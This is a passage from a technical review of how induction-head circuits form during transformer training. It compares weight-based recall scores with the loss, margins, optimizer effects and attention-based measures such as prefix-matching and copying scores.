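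Their theoretical analysis makes this more precise for a simplified task, in which a single trigger occurs once at a random position $t_q$ and once more at the end. Suppose that $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ have already learned their pairs and $W_K^1$ starts from zero. After one gradient step, the strength of the pair that links position $t-1$ to position $t$ is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{P(t_q = t-1)}{t}.$$

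The numerator is the probability that the trigger first occurs at position $t-1$. The denominator comes from the even attention in the first layer, which gives each of the $t$ visible positions $1/t$ of the weight.

If characters occur independently, a character that makes up 5% of a text has about a 3% chance of first occurring at position 10 and about a two-in-a-million chance of first occurring at position 200. For a character that makes up 0.5% of the text, the two probabilities are 0.48% and 0.18%. Late positions therefore get their training signal almost entirely from rare triggers. Even for the rarer character, after dividing by $t$, the pair that starts at position 200 is about 47 times weaker than the pair that starts at position 10.

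The trained matrices have the same pattern. In $W_K^1$, the scores of the correct pairs are weaker at late positions. In $W_K^2$, they are weaker for some triggers, apparently the capital letters, which occur less often in the text and so become triggers less often. In $W_O^2$, the correct scores are nearly equal, as expected when every character is equally likely to be a successor. So a matrix learns pairs that are common in the data before rare ones, and a recall score that counts all pairs equally can stay low after the matrix has learned the common ones.

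An experiment by Wang and Sato gives an idea of how little the late pairs matter. They trained a network with absolute positions on sequences of 128 characters and tested it on sequences of 256, so training never used the second half of the positions. In-context accuracy fell only to 79%. Their attention maps show that the first-layer head stopped attending to the previous character after about position 100. A network in that state can still answer most of the questions if most first occurrences are in the part of the sequence where the head works. The 79% is an average over the whole sequence, though, and accuracy in the second half alone must have been lower. A network with relative positions did not lose accuracy on the same test.

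### Learning the bigrams at the same time

In their second group of experiments, Bietti and colleagues put $W_F$ back and trained all the layers together on every character, for 500 steps at a learning rate of 1.

The network learned the bigrams first. In the early steps, the global loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of $W_F$ and the true bigram table both dropped quickly. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. With three random triggers per sequence, it fell from a little over 2 nats to a minimum of roughly 1, so $W_F$ alone never matched the table closely.

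The recall of $W_O^2$ also rose quickly at the start, while in-context predictions improved only slightly. The rest of the in-context learning took longer, which Bietti and colleagues attribute to the slower key matrices. This is better evidence for early warning than the frozen runs, because the key matrices were not frozen here. The ordinary training loss is hard to use as a reference because its first large drop comes from learning the bigrams. An observer who mistook that drop for the arrival of induction would conclude that the recall score had given no warning.

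The output matrix behaved differently than when it was trained alone. With three random triggers, its recall stayed below about 0.7, although in-context accuracy reached somewhere between 0.75 and 0.95. Later in training, both its recall and the match between $W_F$ and the bigram table fell slightly.

Bietti and colleagues suggest that $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ had begun to compute the prediction jointly. $W_F$ receives the output of the induction head along with the current character, so it can use that output to improve the prediction, for example by detecting whether a character is a trigger in this sequence. The list of target associations is based on the assumption that $W_O^2$ does all the copying and $W_F$ stores only bigrams. When that assumption fails, the recall of $W_O^2$ no longer measures how well the network copies. A warning system with a recall threshold of 0.9 for this matrix would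 have missed the jump, which is a reason to prefer a threshold just above chance.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, found the same order between global and in-context learning on a noisier version of the task. Every sequence has the same single trigger. The correct successor for that sequence follows the trigger half the time, and a "noise" token, which is the same in all sequences, follows it the other half. The noise token can therefore be learned from the whole data set, like a bigram, while the correct successor depends on the sequence.

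Chen and colleagues used a network twice as wide, with a two-layer feed-forward network after each attention layer. It learned to predict the noise token within very few steps and only then began to learn the correct successor. The margin of the noise token over all other tokens in the second feed-forward layer rose early. The induction head formed more slowly, and they describe its formation as much like that in the earlier work. When they removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained network, the network gave the correct successor a probability of about 0.98, so knowledge of the noise token and knowledge of the correct successor had ended up in different places. They did not compute recall scores for the attention matrices.

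### How the data change the speed

The choice of triggers had a large effect on how fast the circuit formed. Bietti and colleagues compared four settings:

- the single most frequent character as the trigger in every sequence
- the sixth to tenth most frequent characters as the triggers in every sequence
- one trigger drawn anew for each sequence
- five triggers drawn anew for each sequence

In-context learning was slower with fewer triggers, with rare fixed triggers, and with triggers that change between sequences.

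The recall curves help locate the delay, which the loss alone could not do. With few or rare triggers, $W_O^2$ seems to learn slowly. Such sequences contain fewer successors to predict, so the matrix gets fewer examples from which to learn its 65 pairs. With changing triggers, the key matrices seem to cause the delay, since $W_K^2$ then has more pairs to store. Bietti and colleagues offer both explanations as hypotheses.

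The four settings isolate only one of the three effects, the number of triggers, by comparing one random trigger with five. The rare fixed triggers differ from the frequent one in both number and frequency, and a random trigger is usually rarer than the most frequent character.

When the triggers were fixed, Bietti and colleagues computed recall for $W_K^2$ only over those triggers, which they note is an easier test. With a single fixed trigger, there is only one pair to check, so the score is either 0 or 1. Any change in the score is therefore a jump, however smoothly the matrix changes, and we can't infer anything about learning from how sudden it is.

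Recall also depended on how the successors were chosen. Bietti and colleagues compared two runs with three random triggers, drawing the successors uniformly from all 65 characters in one run and from the bigram table in the other. $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ reached a lower recall with bigram successors. When "h" is a trigger, for example, its successor is often "e", which $W_F$ already predicts, so the remaining error is small and little gradient reaches the induction circuit. $W_K^1$ reached about the same recall in both runs, since a previous-token head is equally useful whatever the successors are.

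The network trained on bigram successors, which had the lower recall, also lost accuracy when Bietti and colleagues tested it on uniform successors, whereas the network trained on uniform successors did well on both. Weighting pairs equally is an advantage here because accuracy on bigram successors mostly reflects common continuations, while recall measures whether the network can copy each of the 65 characters, including those that are rare in training.

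All these runs use the simplified transformer with frozen embeddings. Bietti and colleagues also trained every weight of one network that had a nonlinear feed-forward network and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer. With five random triggers, its loss, accuracy and recall curves looked similar to those of the simplified model. But because its embeddings also changed, a rise in recall does not necessarily come from the matrix itself.

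### Which rises come before the jump

Recall for the output matrix rises before the jump both when the key matrices are frozen and when all the layers train together. Recall for $W_K^2$ rises early only in the run where $W_K^1$ was frozen. That run shows that $W_K^2$ can learn before there is a previous-token head. The theoretical analysis implies that accuracy should still be poor at that point, because without this head the network tends to predict the trigger itself. It is unclear how long this stage lasts when nothing is frozen, and it may be too short to be useful as a warning. $W_K^1$ completes the circuit, so recall for its early positions should rise together with accuracy. Bietti and colleagues did not set a threshold for any of the scores or count the steps between a rise in recall and the jump, so their curves show the order of events but not the lead time.

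Each setting has only one recall curve, with no reported repeats using different random seeds. The finding that the key matrices cannot learn before the output matrix comes from a single run with frozen weights, and the order of the two key matrices comes from comparing two such runs. The early rise of $W_O^2$ has broader support, from the run with frozen key matrices, the runs at six widths and the joint training.

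Wang and Sato provide a partial replication. They used the same text and batch size, five triggers and a learning rate of 0.2. They also left out $W_F$ and trained only on the successors, but their network had a width of 256. Their recall results concern $W_K^1$, so they support the gap between early and late positions but do not test the order of the three matrices.

More repeats would take little compute. Wang and Sato's training run of 1,000 steps took half an hour on one A100, a data-centre GPU, so twenty seeds would take about ten hours. Bietti and colleagues have released their code, as have Chen and colleagues. With twenty runs, a researcher could compare how much the timing of the jump and the timing of each matrix's rise in recall vary between seeds, and see whether a network in which the recall score of $W_O^2$ rises early also learns induction early.

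## Why recall can rise before the loss falls

Recall depends only on which candidate scores highest, while the loss also depends on how far ahead the correct candidate is and on whether the rest of the circuit works. This is why the output matrix could learn its pairs before accuracy rose. Recall can also be low after the loss has fallen if the matrix still hasn't learned its rare pairs.

### What one gradient step stores

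Take a matrix $W$ between fixed embeddings, an input vector $x$ and a correct next token $y$. The logit of token $k$ is $\xi_k = w_U(k)^\top W x$, and the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\xi_y + \log \sum_j e^{\xi_j}.$$

Raising $\xi_k$ slightly changes the loss at the rate $\hat{p}(k \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$, which is the probability that the network gives to $k$, minus one if $k$ is correct. The gradient of $\xi_k$ with respect to $W$ is the outer product $w_U(k)\,x^\top$. By the chain rule,

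$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_k \big(\hat{p}(k \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\big)\, w_U(k)\, x^\top.$$

The bracket is negative only for the correct token, so each example strengthens only $w_U(y)\,x^\top$, the pair that the matrix should store.

Real inputs also contain parts that have nothing to do with the answer. Bietti and colleagues show that averaging over many examples removes them. Suppose that $W$ starts at zero, so every token gets probability $1/N$, and that all $N$ tokens are equally common as answers. One step of size $\eta$ then gives

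$$W_1 = \eta \sum_k \tfrac{1}{N}\, w_U(k)\,\delta_k^\top,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the average input when the answer is $k$ minus the average over all inputs. In their example, the input is the answer's own embedding plus the vector of a random position. The position part has the same average for every answer, so it cancels in $\delta_k$.

With perpendicular embeddings of length one, the correct output now scores higher than every wrong one by exactly $\eta/N$. Recall is therefore 1 after a single step, however small. With $\eta = 1$ and 65 tokens, that step raises the probability of the correct token from 1.54% to 1.56%.

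A network normally starts from random weights, so the learned signal first has to outgrow the random scores already in the matrix. At a width of 128, those scores are typically about 0.09 in size. Once every pair has gained a signal of that size, roughly 10% of pairs are recalled correctly when there are 65 candidates. Recall rises to roughly 40% when the signal is twice as large, 70% at three times and over 90% at four times.

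When recall passes 90%, the signal is still only about 0.35, which raises the probability of the correct token to about 2.2% and lowers the loss from 4.2 to 3.8 nats. For a probability of one half, the correct score has to exceed the other 64 by $\ln 64$, or about 4.2. The gradient shrinks only when the probability becomes sizeable, so the signal grows at a nearly constant rate for most of the way. Recall would therefore pass 90% in less than a tenth of the time that the matrix needs to reach a probability of one half. This rough estimate assumes clean inputs and equally common tokens.

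### Why the output matrix learns first

In the transformer, the output matrix receives an average over the whole context instead of a clean input. Bietti and colleagues analyse this case in their simplified task, which has one trigger and equally common tokens. They start each matrix at zero and give each one gradient step on unlimited data, in the order $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$, $W_K^1$.

While the key matrices are zero, the second-layer head gives each of the $T$ positions a weight of $1/T$. If the answer is $k$, $k$ always appears right after the first trigger, while the tokens elsewhere are unrelated to the answer. Averaged over many such sequences, the head's output contains $1/T$ more of $k$'s value vector than usual. One step turns this excess into a score of about $\eta/(NT)$ for each correct pair, and wrong pairs get scores about $N$ times smaller.

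The predictions stay near chance, and a larger step would not help, because each token's logit is now proportional to its share of the context. If the correct successor occurs only once, like many other tokens, it gets the same logit as they do.

The step also stores pairs that the circuit does not need. The first layer spreads its attention evenly too, so every position after the successor contains a small contribution from that token. $W_O^2$ learns to map this contribution to the successor's output embedding. The strength of this extra pair relative to the correct pair is the expected value of $\sum_{t=t_o}^{T} 1/t$, where $t_o$ is the successor's first position. If all positions are equally likely, this is about 1, so the two pairs are about equally strong. Recall doesn't reflect the extra pair, because the score tests $W_O^2$ only on clean value vectors. Bietti and colleagues expect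 later training to remove such pairs once the heads attend to the right tokens.

The gradient of $W_K^2$ depends on what $W_O^2$ has learned. Attending more to a position lowers the loss if the value there raises the correct token's logit by more than the average position does. If the pairs in $W_O^2$ have strength $\alpha$, the successor's position raises the correct logit by about $\alpha$, and the other positions raise it by about zero. The successor's position also contains a small share of the trigger's mark, so the gradient links this mark to the trigger's embedding with a strength proportional to $\alpha$. If $W_O^2$ is frozen at random values, the scores have no systematic relation to the correct answer, which explains why the key matrices made no progress in that run.

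After this step, the predictions are still often near chance. If the first trigger is at position 10, the evenly spread first-layer attention puts a tenth of the trigger's mark at position 10, an eleventh at position 11 and a twelfth at position 12. The second-layer head responds to all of these positions, but most strongly to position 10, which holds the trigger, rather than position 11, which holds the successor.

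$W_K^1$ is learned last because its gradient contains the product $\alpha\alpha'$, where $\alpha'$ is the strength of the pairs in $W_K^2$. If both strengths are a tenth of their later values, the signal for $W_K^1$ is a hundredth of its later value. When all three matrices train together, progress in one therefore increases the gradients of the others.

The mathematical guarantee covers a much narrower case than the experiments. For $W_K^2$, the useful signal is of order $1/T$ and the bound on the unwanted terms is of order $T/N$. The signal is certain to be larger only if the vocabulary size $N$ exceeds roughly $T^2$, which is about 65,000 for sequences of 256 tokens, but the experiments used a vocabulary of 65. Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and say a finer analysis could tighten it. They also replace the second-layer softmax with a linear approximation to derive the step for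 $W_K^1$, and they feed each matrix only some of the vectors it would normally receive. The argument gives a plausible mechanism for the order in which the three matrices learn, but it does not predict how many steps separate them.

### Small margins and the softmax

Recall reaches 1 as soon as every margin is positive, but a head needs large margins to attend to one position. Suppose that a head chooses among 256 keys, the correct key is ahead by a margin $m$, and the other 255 are tied. The softmax gives the correct key the weight

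$$a = \frac{e^m}{e^m + 255}.$$

The same formula with 64 in place of 255 gives the probability of the correct token in a vocabulary of 65. Recall is 1 in every row of this table.

| Margin | Attention on the correct key, out of 256 | Probability of the correct token, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 7% | 24% |
| 5.54 | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | 92% | 98% |

The percentages are minimums for each margin, because the correct key gets the least attention when all the wrong keys tie. If one wrong key is close and the others are far behind, a margin of 1 gives the correct key 73% of the attention.

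The formula also shows how steady growth in a matrix can produce a rise in attention that looks sudden. If the margin grew by 0.1 per step, recall would be 1 from the first step, but attention on the correct key would stay below 10% for the first 33 steps and pass 90% about 44 steps later. In practice the growth is unlikely to be steady. The attention weight changes with the margin at the rate $a(1-a)$, which is about 64 times larger at 50% attention than at the start. This factor also appears in the gradient, so the key margins grow faster as the head begins to attend to the correct key.

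The effect of one matrix's margin on the loss also depends on the margins of the other matrices. The head's contribution to the correct logit is roughly its attention on the right position times the margin in $W_O^2$. Suppose that margin is 5 and the other positions contribute nothing on balance. To give the correct token a probability of one half, the head has to put 83% of its attention on the right position, which requires a key margin of about 7.1. At a key margin of 1, the head would add only 0.05 to the correct logit.

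### All three parts at once

The circuit has to look up the previous position, match the trigger and copy the successor, and it usually fails if one of these steps fails. If each step independently succeeds in a fraction $r$ of cases, the whole circuit succeeds in $r^3$ of them. With $r = 0.5$ the circuit succeeds in 12.5% of cases, and with $r = 0.9$ it succeeds in 72.9%. For the circuit to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

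When the matrices have unequal recall, the product of their scores depends mostly on the lowest. If the two key matrices each have a recall of 0.2, raising the output matrix's recall from 0.2 to 1 raises the product only from 0.008 to 0.04, so the effect on accuracy would be easy to miss.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises a transformer's weights in 19 numbers and tracks them during training. Three of the numbers become larger than the rest. Together they form an induction head and account for the drop in loss. Removing the other 16 made the induction head form slightly sooner.

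Treating the failures as independent is a simplification. Failures to copy should be close to independent of the other failures, because successors are drawn uniformly, regardless of the trigger or its position. But rare triggers tend to first occur late in a sequence, and both rare triggers and late positions are slow to learn. These failures will often coincide, which makes the circuit's success rate higher than the product. The previous-token head also has several chances to work when a trigger is common. If it works at half of all positions and the trigger has occurred three times before, there is an 87.5% chance that it worked for at least one of those occurrences.

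### When recall lags behind the loss

Suppose the $k$-th most common character has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, and a matrix has learned the 33 most common of 65 characters. Its recall is 51%, but those 33 characters make up 86% of the text. If the network predicted them perfectly and guessed uniformly on the rest, its loss would have fallen from 4.2 to 0.6 nats. Someone waiting for 90% recall would conclude that the circuit was only half formed.

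Rare pairs fall behind because the gradient averages over the training data. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, solve the simplest case exactly. With perpendicular embeddings of length one and only two possible outputs, the margin of an input that occurs with frequency $p$ follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{2p}{1 + e^m}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad m + e^m = 2pt + 1$$

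if the matrix starts at zero. The margin first grows in proportion to $pt$. As the prediction improves, the gradient shrinks and the growth becomes logarithmic. For one token that makes up 10% of the data and another that makes up 0.1%, the solution gives:

| Training time $t$ | Margin of the common token | Margin of the rare token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.28 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 9.90 | 5.28 |

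The rare token's margin catches up with the common token's only as a ratio. It rises from about an eightieth of the common token's margin to more than half, while the difference between the two margins approaches $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Cabannes and colleagues prove that in the long run the matrix gives every pair equal strength relative to the matrix's overall size, regardless of how often each pair occurs.

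Every margin in the table is positive, so recall is 1 throughout and frequency has no effect on it. Recall lags only if a rare pair starts out wrong or becomes wrong during training. Most pairs start out wrong when the starting matrix is random, because some competitor scores higher. By the same equation, a pair that starts at a margin of −0.2 needs about 2 units of time to reach zero if its token makes up 10% of the data, but about 190 if it makes up 0.1%.

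A pair becomes wrong through interference between similar inputs. Cabannes and colleagues study two tokens whose input vectors have an inner product $\rho$. Each update for one token then also affects the other. With frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and perpendicular outputs, a step of size $\eta$ from zero gives the second token the margin

$$m_2 = \eta\,(p_2 - \rho\,p_1).$$

If $\rho\,p_1$ exceeds $p_2$, the common token pushes the rare token's margin in the wrong direction. In one case plotted in the paper, $p_1 = 0.75$, $p_2 = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.95$. With a step size of 10, the common token's margin rises to 5.1 and the rare token's falls to −4.6, so the rare token's correct output gets a probability of 1%. The matrix now has one of its two pairs right, but the loss has risen from 0.69 to 1.16 nats.

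The damage is temporary because the common token's gradient fades once that token is well predicted, and the rare token then recovers. Cabannes and colleagues prove that in this two-token case both margins eventually become positive for any step size. Large steps speed up later progress but cause stronger oscillations early on, so recall in a run with a high learning rate may fall and rise again before it settles.

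An overlap of 0.95 is far above the overlap of about 0.09 between random vectors in 128 dimensions. At an overlap of 0.09, by the two-token formula, a token starts in the wrong direction only if it is at least 11 times rarer than the other. Frequency ratios that large are common among written characters, but with many tokens the pushes from different neighbours partly cancel.

If the matrix is too small for its list of pairs, it may never get some of them right. In simulations with five tokens in three dimensions, the matrix favoured the most frequent tokens. Cabannes and colleagues also found cases with three tokens in two dimensions where the matrix with the lowest loss gets the most frequent pair wrong, even though another matrix would make fewer errors. In such cases, gradient descent can lower recall as it lowers the loss. The simplified transformer should have enough capacity to avoid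 this.

Cabannes and colleagues also measured margins in that transformer. They used 64 tokens and 16,384 fixed sequences, computed each gradient on the whole data set, and trained only on successors that the context reveals. The margins in $W_O^2$ oscillated more at first when they trained all three matrices than when they trained this matrix alone. Once the attention heads had formed, the margins rose to large values at similar speeds, which Cabannes and colleagues attribute to the uniform choice of successors. The late rise fits the softmax calculation, since $W_O^2$ can have its pairs in the right order early and still gain most of its margin after the heads start to work. The plots cover five tokens per matrix, and Cabannes and colleagues did not compare the timing of margins and recall.

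### Rare tokens and the optimizer

How far rare pairs fall behind depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the words by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the data. With stochastic gradient descent, the loss on the rarest groups hardly fell. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, reduced the loss on all ten groups.

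A toy problem can explain the difference. At each step, the error on a word is multiplied by $1 - \eta p$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the word's frequency. Training becomes unstable if $\eta$ is much larger than $1/p$ for the most common word. If that word makes up 10% of the data, a step size of 10 removes its error in one step, while the error on a word that makes up 0.1% shrinks by only 1% per step.

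*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three optimizers on a single associative memory in which 20% of the facts account for 80% of the training examples. After one step of plain gradient descent from zero, each fact's margin is proportional to its frequency, so a common fact has 16 times the margin of a rare one. With 1,000 facts, a step large enough to raise the probability of the correct answer to 90% for common facts raises it to only about 0.2% for rare ones, compared with 0.1% by chance. Recall is still 1, because the correct answer ranks first for all 1,000 facts.

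Muon, a newer optimizer, gives all the independent directions of an update the same strength. Wang and colleagues prove that it learns common and rare facts almost equally well in this setting. A simplified version of Adam does so only for some embeddings. In an experiment with a 160-million-parameter model and biographical facts about more than 200,000 people, all three optimizers learned the common facts quickly. Muon did best on the rare facts, and gradient descent did worst.

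Bietti and colleagues trained using gradient descent with momentum, which Kunstner and colleagues found does much less than Adam to close the gap between common and rare words. The choice of optimizer may therefore partly explain the weak pairs for capital letters and late positions, and the lag between loss and recall could be smaller with Adam or Muon.

Kunstner and colleagues also point out that rare words together make up a large part of ordinary language. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the $k$th most common token has frequency proportional to $1/k$, the rarest 90% of the vocabulary accounts for about a fifth of the text. If a model still guessed uniformly on these tokens, they alone would add 2.2 nats to the loss. Recall would be 10%, although the model would already have learned the tokens that make up 80% of the text. A large unlearned tail would therefore limit improvement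 in both loss and recall, but it would affect the loss less.

### Margins and frequency weights

A researcher could track margins instead of recall, since margins keep changing after recall reaches 1. A useful reference point is $\ln(n-1)$, the margin that guarantees the correct one of $n$ candidates at least half of the softmax weight. It is 4.2 for $W_O^2$ and 5.5 for $W_K^1$. The median margin is a better summary than the mean, because a few very large margins can raise the mean while many pairs are still wrong. A low percentile is also worth plotting, because the slowest pairs are the ones that interference affects.

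A raw margin depends on both the overall size of the matrix and how clearly it separates right scores from wrong ones. Giorlandino and colleagues rescale each trained matrix so that its wrong scores have a variance of one, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The margin then measures signal relative to noise. The rescaled margin suits the earliest phase of training, when the matrix is still moving away from its random initialization and recall is low. It doesn't show how sharply a head attends, because the softmax acts on the raw scores.

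Another option is to apply the softmax to the scores and average the probabilities of the correct candidates. This average reflects the size of the margins and stays between 0 and 1, but it is nearly flat while recall climbs, so it loses most of the early signal. The product of the three matrices' recall scores should follow accuracy more closely than any single score, but it also stays low until the last matrix has learned its pairs. Recall can show progress early because it does not depend on whether the network can already use what a matrix has stored.

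Weighting pairs by frequency corrects the lag from rare pairs. Cabannes and colleagues measure error as the total frequency of the inputs that the matrix gets wrong, so one minus this error is a frequency-weighted recall. The weights should reflect how often the task needs each pair, so they differ between matrices. For $W_O^2$ with uniform successors, the weights are all equal, and weighted recall is the same as unweighted recall. For $W_K^2$, the weights follow the frequency of each trigger. For $W_K^1$, they follow the probability that a trigger first occurs at a given position. Bietti and colleagues' separate curve for positions before 64 is a rough form of this last weighting.

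The weighted score is noisier near chance. With 65 characters and frequencies proportional to $1/k$, the most common character has a weight of 21%. A random matrix that gets this one pair right by chance would therefore score at least 21%, far above the three-times-chance threshold of about 5%. The same pair adds only 1.5% to plain recall, so plain recall is safer for detecting the first rise, while the weighted score is better for judging how much of the task a matrix can already handle.

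## Measures read from attention patterns and head outputs

Computing recall requires a list of the pairs that a matrix should store. Most work on induction heads instead measures what a head does when the model runs on a test text, including which tokens the head attends to and how its output changes the model's predictions. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head purely by this behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head has to attend to the token that induction predicts (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Heads do both to varying degrees, so each property gets its own score.

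### Where a head attends

For the prefix-matching score, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones. They repeat the sequence four times, put a start-of-text token in front, run the model on the result and record the attention weights of every head. With $a_{ts}$ for the attention from position $t$ to position $s$, $z_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $\mathcal{T}$ for the positions from the second copy onwards, the score is

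$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \;\sum_{s \le t,\; z_{s-1} = z_t} a_{ts},$$

averaged over ten such texts. The tokens are random because ordinary text offers a shortcut. A head that attends to any earlier word that could plausibly come next will often pick the right one without matching anything. The start token gives the head somewhere to put its attention when there is no match, which is what Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads do.

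The example text is a start token followed by two copies of three random tokens: start, A, B, C, A, B, C. The table shows invented attention weights for one head at positions in the second copy, with the correct targets in bold.

| Current token | Start | 1st A | 1st B | 1st C | 2nd A | 2nd B | 2nd C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd A | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 2nd B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
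| 2nd C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | **0.20** | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The second A should attend to the first B, because that B came right after the first A. The last token should attend to the second A, because that A came right after the first C. The prefix-matching score is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.20)/3 = 0.50. A head with even attention would score 0.17.

A recall-style count, the fraction of rows in which the correct position gets the most attention, would be 2/3. If the 0.70 dropped to 0.30 and the other four positions in that row gained 0.10 each, the count would still be 2/3, but the prefix-matching score would fall to 0.37.

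Published scores are not all on the same scale. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) repeats 50 random tokens four times, whereas *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses two copies. With more than two copies, a token can have several correct targets. Summing the attention to these targets gives a perfect head a score of 1, but averaging all the individual weights would give it only 0.5 with four copies. Crosbie and Shutova describe an average yet report scores of up to 0.98, so they presumably sum the weights. The score expected by chance depends on the length of the text. Uniform attention would score about 0.03 on Olsson and colleagues' text and 0.014 on Yin and Steinhardt's.

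The previous-token score is the average attention from each token to the one just before it, $a_{t,t-1}$, on a text from the training data. Over the three rows of the table it is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07, so the invented head is not a previous-token head. In the simplified transformer, recall for $W_K^1$ measures the same property from the weights instead of from behaviour.

A replication by Redwood Research, which Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, measured how much of a head's function these patterns capture. In two-layer attention-only transformers, Redwood replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. Exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of what the previous-token head contributed. For the induction head, attending to the start token and to exact matches recovered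 about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

### What a head adds to the prediction

The copying score also uses 25 random tokens, without repeats. Olsson and colleagues multiply the head's output by the output embeddings, skipping all later layers, to find its direct effect on each logit. They subtract the mean effect, set negative values to zero, and compute how much of the remaining increase goes to the token that the head attends to. This ratio runs from 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended one. They rescale it to run from −1 to 1. A score of zero is the midpoint of the range, so a head with a slightly negative score may still favour the attended token over most others.

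Elhage and colleagues had already found a way to measure copying without any text. For a head with value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$, they form

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E,$$

where the columns of $W_E$ are the token embeddings and the rows of $W_U$ are the output embeddings. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the amount by which full attention to token $k$ raises the logit of token $j$. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens that $M$ only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. If that number is positive, attending to the combination raises the logits of the same combination. The eigenvalue copying score is

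$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The copying score is 1 if all eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are positive and about 0 for a random matrix, whose positive and negative eigenvalues balance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

Recall is therefore not the only measure that comes from the weights. In the simplified transformer, $M$ contains the same numbers used to compute the recall of $W_O^2$. This recall is the fraction of columns whose largest entry is on the diagonal. Elhage and colleagues considered almost the same measure as an alternative to the eigenvalues, counting how often a token raises its own probability more than any other token's. They kept the eigenvalues as a working summary without claiming that it was the best one.

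Two small matrices show how the scores can come apart:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $M_1$ are 1 and 2, so its eigenvalue score is 1, the maximum. But both columns have their largest entry in the second row, so the head promotes the second token most whichever token it attends to, and recall is 1/2. Elhage and colleagues warn about matrices of this kind, which have only positive eigenvalues but still lower some tokens' own logits.

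For $M_2$, recall is 1, but the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the eigenvalue score is 0. Adding 1 to every entry turns $M_2$ into the identity matrix, which has a score of 1. This doesn't change the network's predictions, because adding a constant to all logits leaves the softmax output the same. The eigenvalue score can therefore change even when the head's behaviour doesn't. Recall and the eigenvalue score may rarely disagree in practice. Olsson and colleagues found that their copying score correlated well with the eigenvalue score in small attention-only models.

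They also built a measure of prefix matching that combines weights and attention. For each earlier head, they compute a matrix of match scores between every token as a query and every mark the head could leave. They weight each matrix by its head's previous-token score, add the matrices up and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. A large trace means that tokens match their own marks, which is what $W_K^2$ has to learn. However, the trace adds up the correct scores without comparing them with the wrong ones. It also stays small until some earlier head attends to the previous token, so it would understate what $W_K^2$ has learned if $W_K^2$ learns before that head does.

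### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues tracked the in-context learning score through training. It is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over 10,000 texts, so a more negative score means that context helps more. Yin and Steinhardt reverse the sign. They call the measure the token-loss difference because "in-context learning" more often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

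This score measures the whole model, and changes unrelated to induction can affect it. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small attention-only models, and removing a head that was not an induction head appeared to increase in-context learning in most cases. They suggest that the damaged model could no longer predict some tokens in the usual way, so context could help more. The score also hides most of the advantage of larger models, which helps explain why it levelled off at about the same value for all sizes. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens, so subtracting the loss at token 50 removes most of that lead.

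### How the measures compare with recall

| Measure | What it requires | Part of the circuit | Effect of margin size | Needs a test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | List of target pairs and their vectors | One matrix | Only the sign counts | No |
| Prefix matching | Repeated random tokens | Second-layer attention and everything that feeds it | Larger margins raise it | Yes |
| Previous-token score | Sample of ordinary text | First-layer attention | Larger margins raise it | Yes |
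| Copying score | Output embeddings | Mainly value and output matrices | Relative sizes count | Yes |
| Eigenvalue copying score | Token and output embeddings | Value and output matrices | Relative sizes count | No |
| In-context learning score | Long ordinary texts | Whole model | Only through the loss | Yes |

All of these measures take little compute compared with training. One prefix-matching measurement uses ten texts of 101 tokens each, about a thousand tokens in total, and scores every head in the model at once. The in-context learning score uses about five million tokens. To compute the eigenvalues, Elhage and colleagues use the fact that $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, which reduces a matrix with 50,000 rows to one with 64, the width of a single head.

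A researcher has to know which matrix does what before computing a recall score. Prefix matching works on any transformer without knowledge of its inner workings, but a low prefix-matching score does not show which part of the circuit is missing.

### Cases where the measures disagree

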